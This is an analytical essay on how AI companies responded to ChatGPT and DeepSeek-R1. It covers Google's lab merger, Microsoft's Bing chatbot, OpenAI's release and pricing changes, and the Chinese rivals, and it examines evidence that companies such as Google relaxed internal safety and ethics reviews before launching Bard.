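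Vinyals believed that work on Gemini began in early 2023. Pichai announced the merger on 20 April, with DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge, and said it would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Alba and Love, 2023). At its May conference, Google showed PaLM 2 and said it was working on Gemini, which it launched on 6 December.

There is no sign that Google had planned the merger before ChatGPT. DeepMind had spent years asking for more independence, and the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had refused. Two years later the parent company absorbed DeepMind into a larger unit. Victor, in *How Google is Planning to Beat OpenAI*, described the merger as an attempt to catch up with and overtake OpenAI. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis, says that after ChatGPT Pichai demanded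 that DeepMind switch to building the language model that became Gemini.

Dean's argument about computing power would have applied even without ChatGPT. Each generation of language models needed more chips than the last, so splitting them between two laboratories became a bigger disadvantage. Noam Shazeer, another of Gemini's leaders, also said that building one very large model requires a company to pool its people and computing. Google might well have merged the laboratories in 2024 or 2025 for that reason alone. But it had kept two laboratories for nine years, and the merger was "organizationally complicated", in Dean's words, with teams eight time zones apart. Companies tend to put off changes like that until something forces them, so ChatGPT explains the timing of the merger better than the reason for it.

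Merging two laboratories can speed up the most advanced work, even though it only redirects existing researchers and chips. If each laboratory had 10,000 chips and was training its own model, together they could train one model on 20,000 chips, in half the time or at twice the size. Google would lose the second model and whatever else those researchers would have done. For anyone who worries mainly about the most capable systems, this counts as a change in development pace, because the date of Google's best model depends on how much of the company's computing it gets.

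Google's later releases are consistent with a faster pace. It announced PaLM in April 2022, PaLM 2 thirteen months later and Gemini seven months after that. In the invented example of Companies A and B, a shorter interval between models was the sign of lasting acceleration. The evidence for Google is thinner, since there are only two intervals and the second is short partly because separate teams were working on PaLM 2 and Gemini at the same time. Google also held back the largest version of Gemini until February 2024, nine months after PaLM 2. Victor reported in 2023 that the merged team was preparing a big launch for the autumn, and Gemini's launch on 6 December only just fits that timing.

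The merger also slowed people down for a while, as the two laboratories had to settle differences over remote working and code, according to Victor. Work on Gemini also took DeepMind's staff away from other subjects. The Spectator's reviewer thought DeepMind might have peaked with AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and the turn to language models is one possible explanation. Google DeepMind did continue its work on proteins, however, and released AlphaFold 3 in May 2024.

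Even if the merger made Google permanently faster, ChatGPT was only one of the events that led to it. Between November 2022 and April 2023, Google also saw the launch of the new Bing, the poor reception of Bard and the launch of GPT-4. GPT-4 may have mattered most to researchers because it was a much stronger model, whereas ChatGPT had mainly shown how many people wanted a chatbot. OpenAI would have released GPT-4 around March even without ChatGPT. ChatGPT probably brought the merger forward by between a few months and two years, and the two organisations' work has stayed combined. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who came from the DeepMind side and said that both organisations had acted "with great urgency" over the merger, now oversees Gemini's development under a reorganisation described in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

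### Microsoft was already building it

Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor, and Kahn wrote that it moved "almost immediately" after ChatGPT to put OpenAI's technology into Bing. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, presented this as an attack on Google, saying, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

Microsoft had started work on a chatbot for Bing well before ChatGPT came out. It had been testing a Bing chat feature, code-named Sydney, on earlier models since late 2020. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's release, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum about the chatbot's behaviour. Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search, wrote in February 2023 that OpenAI had shared its next model with Microsoft the previous summer, and that seeing it had inspired his team to explore combining it with Bing. Microsoft confirmed that the model was GPT-4 on 14 March 2023,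 the day OpenAI launched it.

A public complaint dated before ChatGPT's launch shows that Microsoft did not get the idea for a Bing chatbot from ChatGPT, but ChatGPT may still have changed the date and scale of the release. The Information reported at the start of January 2023 that Microsoft hoped to launch a version of Bing with OpenAI's technology before the end of March. Microsoft began a limited preview on 7 February, five weeks before OpenAI launched GPT-4. If Microsoft would otherwise have waited for GPT-4's launch, ChatGPT brought the release forward by about five weeks. The dates don't show whether ChatGPT's popularity also persuaded Microsoft to give the chatbot a bigger place in the product than it had intended.

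Microsoft's large investment in OpenAI, announced on 23 January 2023, has a similar history. Newspapers reported in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, that the two companies were discussing new funding. ChatGPT is therefore very unlikely to have started the talks, though its great popularity over the following two months may have improved the terms for OpenAI.

This record limits how much effect ChatGPT can have had on Google. Even without ChatGPT, Microsoft would probably have put GPT-4 into Bing in the first half of 2023, and Google would have had to respond to a direct attack on search. It is less clear that Google would have been as alarmed. Bing's share of the search market was about 2.8% in July 2023, essentially the same as before it added the chatbot, while Google's had risen slightly to 93.1%, according to StatCounter figures cited by Kahn. ChatGPT had 1.8 billion visits that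 June. The new Bing did not attract users the way ChatGPT's free chat window did, so on its own it might have caused a milder emergency at Google.

### Meta and Baidu

On 15 November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers and other reference material, with a public demo. Scientists quickly found that it produced fluent nonsense and invented references, and Meta took the demo down after three days. The release shows that a large company was willing to put out a flawed model without pressure from ChatGPT. Galactica's reception also gave Google's executives a recent example of the embarrassment they feared. It makes ChatGPT's much warmer welcome more striking, since ChatGPT also invented things.

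On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models available to researchers who applied. Copies leaked online about a week later, and people outside research began to run and modify them. Meta's documentation dates the training to between December 2022 and February 2023, just after ChatGPT's launch, but Meta's researchers would have had to choose the design and assemble more than a trillion tokens of text before training began. Meta had also given researchers a comparable model, OPT, in May 2022. LLaMA continued that practice, and ChatGPT at most affected how much attention LLaMA received.

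Three days after LLaMA, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced a new product group for generative AI, which brought together teams from across the company. The timing makes ChatGPT a likely cause of this redirection. Meta had no search business to defend and no popular chatbot, but it reorganised in much the same way as Google, seven weeks before Google's merger. Perhaps ChatGPT alarmed companies whether or not it threatened their main product. Or perhaps the rising cost of training was pushing all large developers to combine scattered teams, in which case some of Google's merger would have happened anyway. Meta's case doesn't show which explanation is right, because every large company was exposed to ChatGPT.

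Baidu resembles Google more closely. It depended on search advertising and had been developing its own language models, under the name Ernie, since 2019. Reuters reported on 30 January 2023 that Baidu planned to launch a chatbot in March, so Google's announcement of Bard on 6 February cannot have prompted the plan. Baidu confirmed the project on 7 February, and its shares rose by about 15% in Hong Kong, although nobody outside the company had used the chatbot. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so the company was not losing users to it. Baidu had more to fear from Chinese competitors who might launch a chatbot first, and more to gain from investors who were rewarding its plans.

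Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, presented Ernie Bot on 16 March with recorded rather than live demonstrations. He admitted that it was imperfect and said that Baidu was showing it because the market demanded it. Baidu's shares fell that day and recovered the next, once people with early access had tried it. Li's account is consistent with ChatGPT having brought the announcement forward, since Baidu already had the models but had lacked a reason to hurry. But most people in China could not use Ernie Bot until 31 August, 274 days after ChatGPT came out, because Baidu first needed the government's approval.

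## What did Western developers change after DeepSeek-R1?

On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote on X that the company would "pull up some releases". Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025) reproduces the post with the date 28 January because of the time difference with India. Altman added that "mostly" OpenAI was excited to continue with its research roadmap. If we take him at his word, OpenAI planned to launch some products earlier without changing its research plans.

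OpenAI launched two products within a week of the post, but it had nearly finished both before R1 appeared. Its strongest forthcoming model, o3, came out later than planned. R1 more clearly affected what OpenAI let people see and download.

| Action | Date | Evidence of an earlier plan | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | Preview on 20 December with an end-of-January target; promise on 17 January to ship in about two weeks | Planned; at most days early |
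| Free users get o3-mini | Promise on 23 January, access on 31 January | OpenAI said in September 2024 that it planned to give free users o1-mini | Planned in kind; R1 may have settled the date |
| Paying users get 150 o3-mini messages a day | 31 January | Altman had promised 100 on 26 January | Probably a reaction |
| OpenAI launches Deep Research | 2 February | Work began about a year before | Planned; perhaps weeks early |
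| OpenAI shows more of o3-mini's reasoning | 6 February | None in public; OpenAI had hidden the reasoning since September 2024 | Reaction |
| Altman publishes a roadmap for GPT-5 and drops o3 as a separate release | 12 February | o3 was due in February or March | Change of product plan; nothing earlier |
| OpenAI releases o3 after all | 16 April | The same February or March target | Late |
| OpenAI releases gpt-oss, with open weights | Announcement on 31 March, release on 5 August | Altman had wanted an open model in October 2022 | The timing is probably a reaction |

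### Launches that were already coming

OpenAI previewed o3-mini, a small and cheap reasoning model, alongside the larger o3 on 20 December 2024. It said o3-mini could be out by the end of January, once outside researchers had tested it, according to BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* On 17 January, three days before R1's release, Altman posted that OpenAI had finalised a version and was "planning to ship in ~a couple of weeks" (Windows Central, 2025). A Reuters report in Business Standard, *OpenAI finalises 'o3 mini' reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* (2025), gave the same end-of-January target, with the full o3 to follow. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, two weeks after Altman's post.

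However, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) relayed a Wired report on launch day that OpenAI had brought the date forward in response to R1. That can be true even if the date moved very little, since "a couple of weeks" is a loose promise. If OpenAI had been planning to launch on 7 February, the release came only one week sooner. For it to have come a month sooner, OpenAI would have to have privately given up the target it set in December and then told the public two weeks in advance that it would meet it, which is hard to believe.

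OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, on 23 January 2025. Bloomberg had reported the previous November that OpenAI was aiming for a January release. Any competitor that launched something in the second half of January would have seen several OpenAI launches follow, whether or not it had caused them.

OpenAI's decision to offer o3-mini to free users is harder to classify. Altman announced it on 23 January (TechRadar, *ChatGPT o3-mini will be free for all*, 2025), three days after the release of R1, which was free to use, but before DeepSeek's app topped the App Store and share prices fell. OpenAI had said in September 2024 that it planned to bring o1-mini, an earlier small reasoning model, to free users. It had not done so four months later, and OpenAI (2025) described o3-mini as the first reasoning model available to free ChatGPT users. R1 may therefore have ended a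 delay in an existing plan. Tech Edition noted that Microsoft made o1 free to users of its Copilot assistant days before o3-mini came out, so both companies made similar moves at about the same time, and both knew about R1.

A smaller change, to ChatGPT Plus limits, is easier to date. On Sunday, 26 January, Altman said that subscribers would get 100 o3-mini queries a day, but they got 150 when the model launched that Friday. OpenAI presented this as tripling the 50 messages a day it had allowed with o1-mini, but the increase over Altman's figure came in the five days when attention to R1 peaked. OpenAI may instead have raised the limit because the model was cheaper to serve than it expected. Still, this is the only case in the episode where a plan stated just before the alarm can be compared with the outcome just after it.

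OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that searches many websites for five to thirty minutes and writes a report with citations, on 2 February 2025, 13 days after R1 (*Introducing deep research*, 2025). Isa Fulford, who co-led the product, described its origins on a podcast about three weeks later (Sequoia Capital, *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*). She said that "maybe around a year ago" OpenAI was having success with training models to think before answering, mostly in mathematics and science, and her group decided to try the same methods on web browsing. She and a colleague built a demonstration, and the team then collected difficult browsing tasks and fine-tuned a version of o3 on them. Fulford had been using the result for months.

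None of that could have happened in 13 days, and OpenAI indicated that the product had little to do with DeepSeek, according to The Washington Times (2025). OpenAI could still have brought the launch forward. Fulford said the underlying model could already put images and graphs in its reports, though the product could not. That gap is consistent with a slightly early launch, but one would expect a similar gap in most launches. If OpenAI did hurry, Google is as plausible a cause as DeepSeek, because it had released a similar agent, also called Deep Research, on 11 December.

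### Showing the reasoning

OpenAI's first reasoning model, launched in September 2024, showed users only a short summary of its intermediate steps, while R1 showed its steps in full. According to TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), OpenAI hid the steps to stop competitors from training their own models on them, but this made it difficult for developers to see where an answer had gone wrong and adjust their prompts.

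On 31 January Altman and several colleagues answered questions on Reddit. When a user asked to see the model's thinking, Altman replied that a more detailed version was coming soon and gave "credit to R1 for updating us". OpenAI introduced the fuller display for o3-mini on 6 February. The only reason its spokesperson gave, in a statement carried by iClarified's *OpenAI Announces Updated 'Chain of Thought' for o3-mini* (2025), was to make the model easier to understand. But *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* (Jackson, 2025) linked the change to R1, as Altman had.

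This is the best-supported reaction to R1 because OpenAI reversed an established policy it had announced no plan to change, and its chief executive named R1 as the cause. The timing also suggests that R1 prompted the change. Google had released an experimental reasoning model with visible steps in December, but OpenAI did not change its own display until R1 became popular.

OpenAI gave up less than it seemed to, because the new display still didn't show the model's raw reasoning. It also had less to protect, because anyone could now download R1 and collect as many of its reasoning steps as they liked, so competitors no longer needed OpenAI's.

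### The stronger models came later

On 12 February, 16 days after promising to pull up releases, Altman announced that OpenAI would "no longer ship o3 as a standalone model". His roadmap, reproduced by Willison (2025), put GPT-4.5 next, as OpenAI's last model without built-in reasoning, followed by GPT-5, a single system that would include o3. Asked when GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would arrive, he answered "weeks / months". *OpenAI to Unify AI Models with GPT-5 Launch* (Waters, 2025) reports that a few weeks earlier Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, had said o3 was on track for February or March.

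Altman explained the GPT-5 plan by saying that OpenAI's product line had become confusing and that users hated having to choose a model from a menu, a reason unrelated to DeepSeek. *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI’s much-anticipated GPT-5* (Nolan, 2025) presented the plan mainly as a way to simplify the products. R1 may have made the problem feel more urgent, since a company that charges for its best models gains little if customers cannot tell which one to use.

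OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February. On 4 April Altman changed course again, saying o3 would come out separately and GPT-5 would follow a few months later. He explained that OpenAI had found it harder than expected to combine everything smoothly and could make GPT-5 better than it had first thought. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, 16 days after the window Weil had given ended and about ten and a half weeks after it began. It released GPT-5 on 7 August, almost six months after the roadmap.

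The release dates of OpenAI's most capable models therefore don't support the idea that R1 pulled releases forward. Comparing those dates with OpenAI's plans isn't conclusive, because o3 might have slipped further without R1. But if OpenAI had felt pressure to answer R1 with its strongest model, it could have shipped o3 in February, as scheduled. Instead, it chose a plan that delayed public access to o3's abilities. When it changed its mind in April, it was also facing competition from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released on 25 March.

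### From "the wrong side of history" to gpt-oss

In the same Reddit session on 31 January, a user asked whether OpenAI would consider releasing model weights and publishing research. Altman's reply was widely reported in shortened form. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) led with that phrase and with the need for a new open-source strategy. The full answer, which Willison (2025) quotes, was more guarded. Altman wrote that OpenAI was discussing the idea, but that not everyone at the company shared his view and it was "not our current highest priority".

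Two months later, on 31 March, Altman committed OpenAI to releasing an open-weight reasoning model in the coming months, its first open language model since GPT-2 in 2019. He said the company had been thinking about this for a long time but other work had taken precedence. Fortune (2025) wrote that DeepSeek might appear, "on its surface", to be the direct cause. OpenAI postponed the release twice over the summer and published gpt-oss on 5 August, 197 days after R1, in two sizes that people could run on their own hardware and use commercially.

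Altman's October 2022 email to the board confirms his claim that he had long thought about releasing an open model. OpenAI did not act on the idea for more than two years, even though Meta published several generations of open-weight models in that time, so a strong open model from a competitor was not enough by itself to move OpenAI. Unlike Meta's models, R1 matched a product that OpenAI was then selling as its best, and it came from China. Silicon UK's *OpenAI’s Altman Promises ‘Much Better’ Models After DeepSeek Reveal* reported Weil telling reporters that R1's success "underscores how important it is that the US wins this race". Altman presented gpt-oss at its launch as an American foundation for others to build on. Both men had an interest in that framing, but it explains why a Chinese release moved the company when Meta's had not.

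R1 probably determined when OpenAI returned to open weights, and may have determined whether it did so at all. But OpenAI did not rush the release, and gpt-oss did not extend what the best models could do. By OpenAI's own account, the larger version performed nearly as well as o4-mini, which OpenAI had been selling since April. GPT-5 came out two days after gpt-oss.

Other American releases are weaker evidence of a reaction to R1. Google had released its first Gemma models in February 2024, and Nvidia had published a large Nemotron model that June, so their open releases after R1 continued an existing practice. Taboga nonetheless lists both model families beside gpt-oss when describing how US laboratories responded to Chinese open-weight models.

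### Prices

DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. The output price matters more in this comparison because customers pay for a reasoning model's intermediate steps as output, even when the provider hides them.

| Model | Date of price | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Output price relative to R1 |
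|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 | $60 | 27 times |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | $2.50 | $10 | 4.6 times |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | $15 | $60 | 27 times |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | $3 | $12 | 5.5 times |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | $0.55 | $2.19 | |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | $1.10 | $4.40 | 2 times |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | $0.10 | $0.40 | 0.2 times |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | February 2025 | $0.075 | $0.30 | 0.1 times |
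| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | $3 | $15 | 6.8 times |
| o3 | April 2025 | $10 | $40 | 18 times |
| o3, after the cut | June 2025 | $2 | $8 | 3.7 times |

OpenAI's o3-mini was 63% cheaper than o1-mini, the model it replaced, whose prices the newsletter article *Reasoning in High Gear* gives as $3 and $12. It looks like a more dramatic response to DeepSeek-R1 when compared with o1. The Decoder pointed out that o3-mini cost 93% less than o1, and OpenAI claimed that it matched o1 in mathematics, coding and science at its medium setting.

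OpenAI's prices were already falling quickly before R1, so some of the 63% drop may have been coming anyway. A customer buying three input tokens for each output token paid an average of $37.50 per million tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and about $4.40 for GPT-4o in August 2024, a fall by a factor of about 4.6 a year. In an essay published at the end of January 2025, Amodei estimated that the cost of a given level of ability was falling by about four times a year, and argued that DeepSeek's models were roughly in line with that trend. He was a competitor with reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but his estimate is close to the rate at which OpenAI's prices fell.

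If o1-mini's price had fallen 4.6-fold a year, it would have dropped by about 45% in the four and a half months before o3-mini appeared, to roughly $1.66 for input and $6.60 for output. OpenAI charged about a third less than that for o3-mini. R1 might explain the gap, since OpenAI had published no price for o3-mini before R1 came out and could have changed it late. The gap could equally be noise, because prices fall in steps when new models arrive. Given the trend, R1 can't account for the whole reduction, let alone the 93%.

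Google's prices show no reaction to R1. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 11 December 2024 and promised general release in January. The model came out a few days late, on 5 February, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens. For short prompts, this was a third more than its predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had cost, and the new Flash-Lite version matched the old price. Google had already cut the price of 1.5 Flash by more than 70% in August 2024, weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4o mini, a cheap model. The Flash models were not reasoning models, so they did not compete directly with R1, but Google charged less per token than DeepSeek did.

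Anthropic's pricing is the closest thing to a test of whether R1 forced prices down. On 24 February, five weeks after R1, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model. It charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the same as for the previous model and almost seven times R1's price for output. Anthropic depended on developers who paid by the token and could switch models fairly easily, so it was at least as exposed to price competition as OpenAI.

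Customers' behaviour helps to explain why Anthropic could do this. Taboga's estimates for OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to many different models, show that closed models from the four leading US laboratories handled 64% of traffic in the week of R1's release and 62% a year later. Total traffic grew fourteenfold in between, so these laboratories were selling far more than before. A study he cites found that between May and September 2025 closed models on OpenRouter cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, against $0.23 for open ones, and still handled about 80% of the traffic. By July 2026 the four laboratories' share had fallen to 23%, but in the months when a price response to R1 would have had to appear, too few customers were leaving to force one.

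OpenAI's largest cut came on 10 June 2025, when it lowered the price of o3 by 80%, 55 days after launching it. This was far faster than the trend in prices. OpenAI said it was serving the same model more efficiently. Competition probably decided how much of the saving it passed on, and DeepSeek had released an improved R1 less than two weeks before. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at $1.25 for input and $10 for output, was closer to o3 in ability and had been cheaper since o3 launched. R1, first released nearly five months earlier, was one of several causes of the June cut.

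DeepSeek had already started a price war in China in May 2024, eight months before R1, when it released its V2 model at about $0.14 per million input tokens. Nine days later ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, priced its own model even lower, and on 21 May Alibaba cut some prices by up to 97% and Baidu made two of its smaller models free. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that summer that he had not meant to provoke anyone and had set the price a little above cost. The Chinese companies were selling similar models to the same customers, and the larger ones could afford to lose money on tokens to win business for their cloud services.

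American companies made no comparable rush to cut prices, in 2024 or after R1. They cut prices in both periods, but at intervals that their competition with each other would explain. DeepSeek had been selling very cheap tokens for months before January 2025, so R1 was new in combining a low price with reasoning at o1's level. That put pressure on the prices of companies selling similar models. In the following weeks, OpenAI lowered its price part of the way toward R1's, while Anthropic left its price unchanged.

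### Meta's war rooms and the Chinese companies

Meta had staked its reputation on making the best open-weight models, so R1 threatened its position more directly than anyone else's. The Information reported by 27 January that Meta had set up four "war rooms" of engineers. Two were to work out how DeepSeek had made training and running its models so cheap, one was to find out what data it might have used, and one was to consider how to redesign Meta's Llama models in light of DeepSeek's. The report relied on unnamed employees, but Zuckerberg told investors on 29 January that DeepSeek had done several new things that Meta was still digesting and hoped to adopt.

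Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, but R1 did not start the project. Zuckerberg had told investors the previous October that Llama 4 was in training and that the smaller versions should arrive early in 2025. Like DeepSeek's models, Llama 4 uses a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only a small part of the network for each token and so needs less computation to run. R1, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. But other companies had used this method for years, and Zuckerberg said on 29 January that Meta had finished the main training of its smallest Llama 4 model.

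According to a later report by The Information, Meta postponed Llama 4 at least twice because it performed poorly at reasoning and mathematics. R1 had raised the standard for Llama 4. If that higher standard contributed to the delay, R1 slowed one of Meta's launches, and the war rooms moved engineers onto problems that R1 had made embarrassing. Meta released Llama 4 without a reasoning model.

Alibaba moved faster. On 29 January, the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday, it released Qwen2.5-Max and claimed that the model beat DeepSeek's V3, the base model underlying R1. Companies rarely release products when most of the country is off work, and Reuters read the timing as a sign of the pressure DeepSeek was putting on its domestic rivals. Alibaba had trained the model on more than 20 trillion tokens, which it could not have done in the nine days after R1's release, so R1 can have changed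 only the date of the announcement.

Other Chinese laboratories were also working on reasoning models. Alibaba released a preview of one in November 2024, eight days after DeepSeek previewed R1. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 on the day R1 launched in January, and ByteDance updated its main model two days later. None of these three releases could have been a response to R1's launch, and their timing shows that several teams already had the necessary ideas.

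Baidu made the sharpest reversal. Robin Li had argued in 2024 that closed models would keep their lead. On 13 February 2025 Baidu said it would make Ernie Bot free from April, and the next day it said it would open the weights of its next model, Ernie 4.5, from 30 June. It made the chatbot free two weeks early, on 16 March, along with a reasoning model offered at half the price of R1, and it published the weights on the promised date. Like OpenAI, Baidu had kept its weights closed through two years of strong open releases by others, then changed its policy within weeks of R1.

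Some companies responded by using R1. Tencent added it to its chatbot in February, and Baidu connected it to its search engine. In the United States, Microsoft began offering R1 through its cloud service on 29 January, although it was OpenAI's largest investor. Nobody could have done this with ChatGPT in 2022, because OpenAI did not release the model's weights. Open weights let a rival respond to a release without building its own model, which may make building a competitor less urgent.

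### Did anyone build stronger models sooner?

Cheaper tokens, a free tier and visible reasoning change who can use a model and on what terms, but they don't make the next model better. If R1 caused a lasting acceleration, it most likely did so by spreading knowledge, because DeepSeek published its methods together with the model.

OpenAI, the leading company, had little to learn from R1. Weil said that R1 was "on par with where we were a number of months ago". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote on 28 January that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas that had led OpenAI to o1. Both had an interest in saying so, but OpenAI had shown o3, a considerably stronger model than R1, a month earlier. Altman conceded on Reddit that OpenAI would keep "less of a lead" than in previous years, VICE reported. Followers could narrow that lead even if OpenAI advanced at the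 same speed as before.

The case is stronger for followers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on 27 January that people could use R1 to "bootstrap any other sufficiently powerful base model into being an AI reasoner". He called this a "one-way ratchet forward" for AI capabilities worldwide. He was referring to distillation, in which a developer gives R1 many problems, collects its worked solutions, and trains another model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek had demonstrated the method by turning six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families into reasoning models, which it published with R1. A group with a decent base model could now skip much of the trial and error of developing a reasoning model.

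There is less evidence that the leading laboratories did the same. William Falcon, chief executive of the start-up Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) on 27 January that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would quickly adopt DeepSeek's improvements, and that he would be "shocked" if they had not done so over the weekend. He did not work for any of these companies and was guessing. They may well have borrowed methods for making training cheaper, but the savings would be at least as likely to go into larger models or more experiments as into earlier launches.

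Launch dates show no speedup in the first half of 2025. OpenAI released o3 after its target window, and Meta postponed Llama 4. Alibaba had released new generations of Qwen in February, June and September 2024, but Qwen3 did not follow until the end of April 2025, about seven months later and the longest gap in the series. The longer gap does not mean that Alibaba was moving more slowly, because Qwen3 was the first generation with reasoning built into the main models, which may have taken longer than an ordinary update. Still, Alibaba had an open copy of R1, a strong base model and strong reasons to hurry, and it took three months after R1's release to ship its next generation.

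## Did rivals become less careful after these launches?

Google became less careful after ChatGPT's launch, and the best evidence comes from its own meetings and documents. Microsoft released a chatbot that its staff had warned against, but the earliest warnings came months before ChatGPT. After R1, reporters found OpenAI testing models for days instead of months, Google published a safety document late, and Anthropic narrowed a promise to pause. Very little evidence links those later changes to R1 in particular.

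### A claim built on one company

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner made the best-known version of the claim in *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), a paper from CSET, the Georgetown research centre. The paper praised Anthropic's delay of Claude and contrasted it with the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

The paper is about costly signals, meaning statements or actions that would hurt the sender if they failed to follow through, and how governments can use them to judge intentions. It did not study how rivals tested their products, but the last of its three case studies covers language models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published a long account of the model's risks. The paper argues that this did little to show OpenAI's commitment to safety, because ChatGPT's launch four months earlier had overshadowed it. According to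 the paper, competitors afraid of falling behind had tried to speed up or get around their internal safety and ethics reviews, and it gives Google's "green lane" as the example.

The New York Times reported on the green lane in January 2023, after seeing an internal presentation. Google was pushing its fairness and ethics reviewers to approve AI products faster. It also planned to find ways for teams developing AI to review their own work, and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a reprint of a Washington Post report, calls the green lane a proposal, so it is unclear how many products went through it.

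Accepting more risk lowers the standard, whereas a faster review can be just as strict, especially at a company whose staff had long complained about red tape. So the presentation supports the authors' claim about Google, but it can't show that competitors in general became less careful. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported only that Meta employees had written memos urging faster approval of AI products. A Meta research director replied that the company paid attention to efficiency but prioritized making the right decisions.

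According to Futurism, which relayed a New York Times report, Altman reprimanded Toner for the paper and wrote in an email that it put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, was investigating the company. His complaint was about the harm a director's criticism could do, and it doesn't show that the criticism was wrong. Toner was also in an awkward position, because she had praised a competitor in print while helping to oversee OpenAI. The quarrel became part of the story of Altman's brief dismissal that November, but the board had other reasons. ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup* reports that concerns about his truthfulness with colleagues had already led to talks in late October about removing him.

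### Google's reviewers and Bard

By the time the CSET paper came out, news outlets had published stronger evidence about Google than the green lane. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report republished by Insurance Journal, is based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former Google workers. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times report now available from Communications Today, is based on interviews with 15 current and former employees of the two companies. Some people may have spoken to both outlets, so the reports don't fully confirm each other.

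Google scores its products in several categories to judge whether they are ready for release. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles, told its members that they might have to compromise to get products out faster. Child safety would still need 100%. For fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she said "80, 85 percent, or something" could be enough for a launch, instead of 99%.

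The score measures readiness, so 85 doesn't mean that 15 in every 100 answers are biased. But Google now accepted a shortfall of 15 to 20 points on fairness, up from one, and within weeks of ChatGPT's launch Gennai gave the pace of releases as the reason. Of the evidence about either launch, this comes closest to showing that a company lowered a standard because of a competitor. Employees also told Bloomberg that Google's leaders became more willing to take risks that month, after deciding that the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an "experiment".

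Alphabet's Kent Walker met the executives on a council that reviews advanced technology and told them that Sundar Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI. In a recording the Times heard, Gennai said Walker told them "This is the company priority" and asked for their concerns before adding, "Let's get in line." Some executives said they would maintain safety standards.

Before Bard's launch, one Google employee who tested it called it "a pathological liar", and another wrote that its advice on landing a plane would often lead to a crash. Nearly 7,000 people viewed an employee's February post pleading with Google not to launch it. In March two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended blocking the release. People familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation from their document and played down the severity of the risks.

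Gennai disputes this. She told the Times that reviewers were not supposed to judge whether an experiment should go ahead, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks they had missed. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided that a limited launch with disclaimers and better guardrails was appropriate. Neither side disputes that the reviewers thought Bard wasn't ready and that Google launched it anyway, but they disagree about whether the reviewers had any right to stop the launch.

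Gennai's explanation suggests that Google's "experiment" label prepared the public for mistakes and also weakened the review of Bard. If reviewers could not recommend against an experiment, the label took away their say over Bard's release, which might otherwise have needed their approval.

Google's reviewers may not have had much power to lose. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead the company's ethical AI team until Google pushed her out in December 2020, told the Post that the people warning about harm had never had any: "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting." Employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, although reviews were required for some sensitive areas, research papers and deals made by Google's cloud business. Gebru thought Google had been slow because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation, which ChatGPT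 then provided.

If Gebru is right, Google's caution had depended on its commercial interests, and ChatGPT changed those interests rather than weakening a strong system of checks. Google did hold products back before 2022, though. In 2020 it judged Meena, a chatbot similar to Bard, too risky to release, according to three people who knew about the process. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said in early 2023 that Google had hesitated over Bard's technology because it "didn't think it was really ready for a product yet" (ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered*). Whether Google feared harm or embarrassment, its caution had protected users from the chatbots' faults, and after ChatGPT it no longer did.

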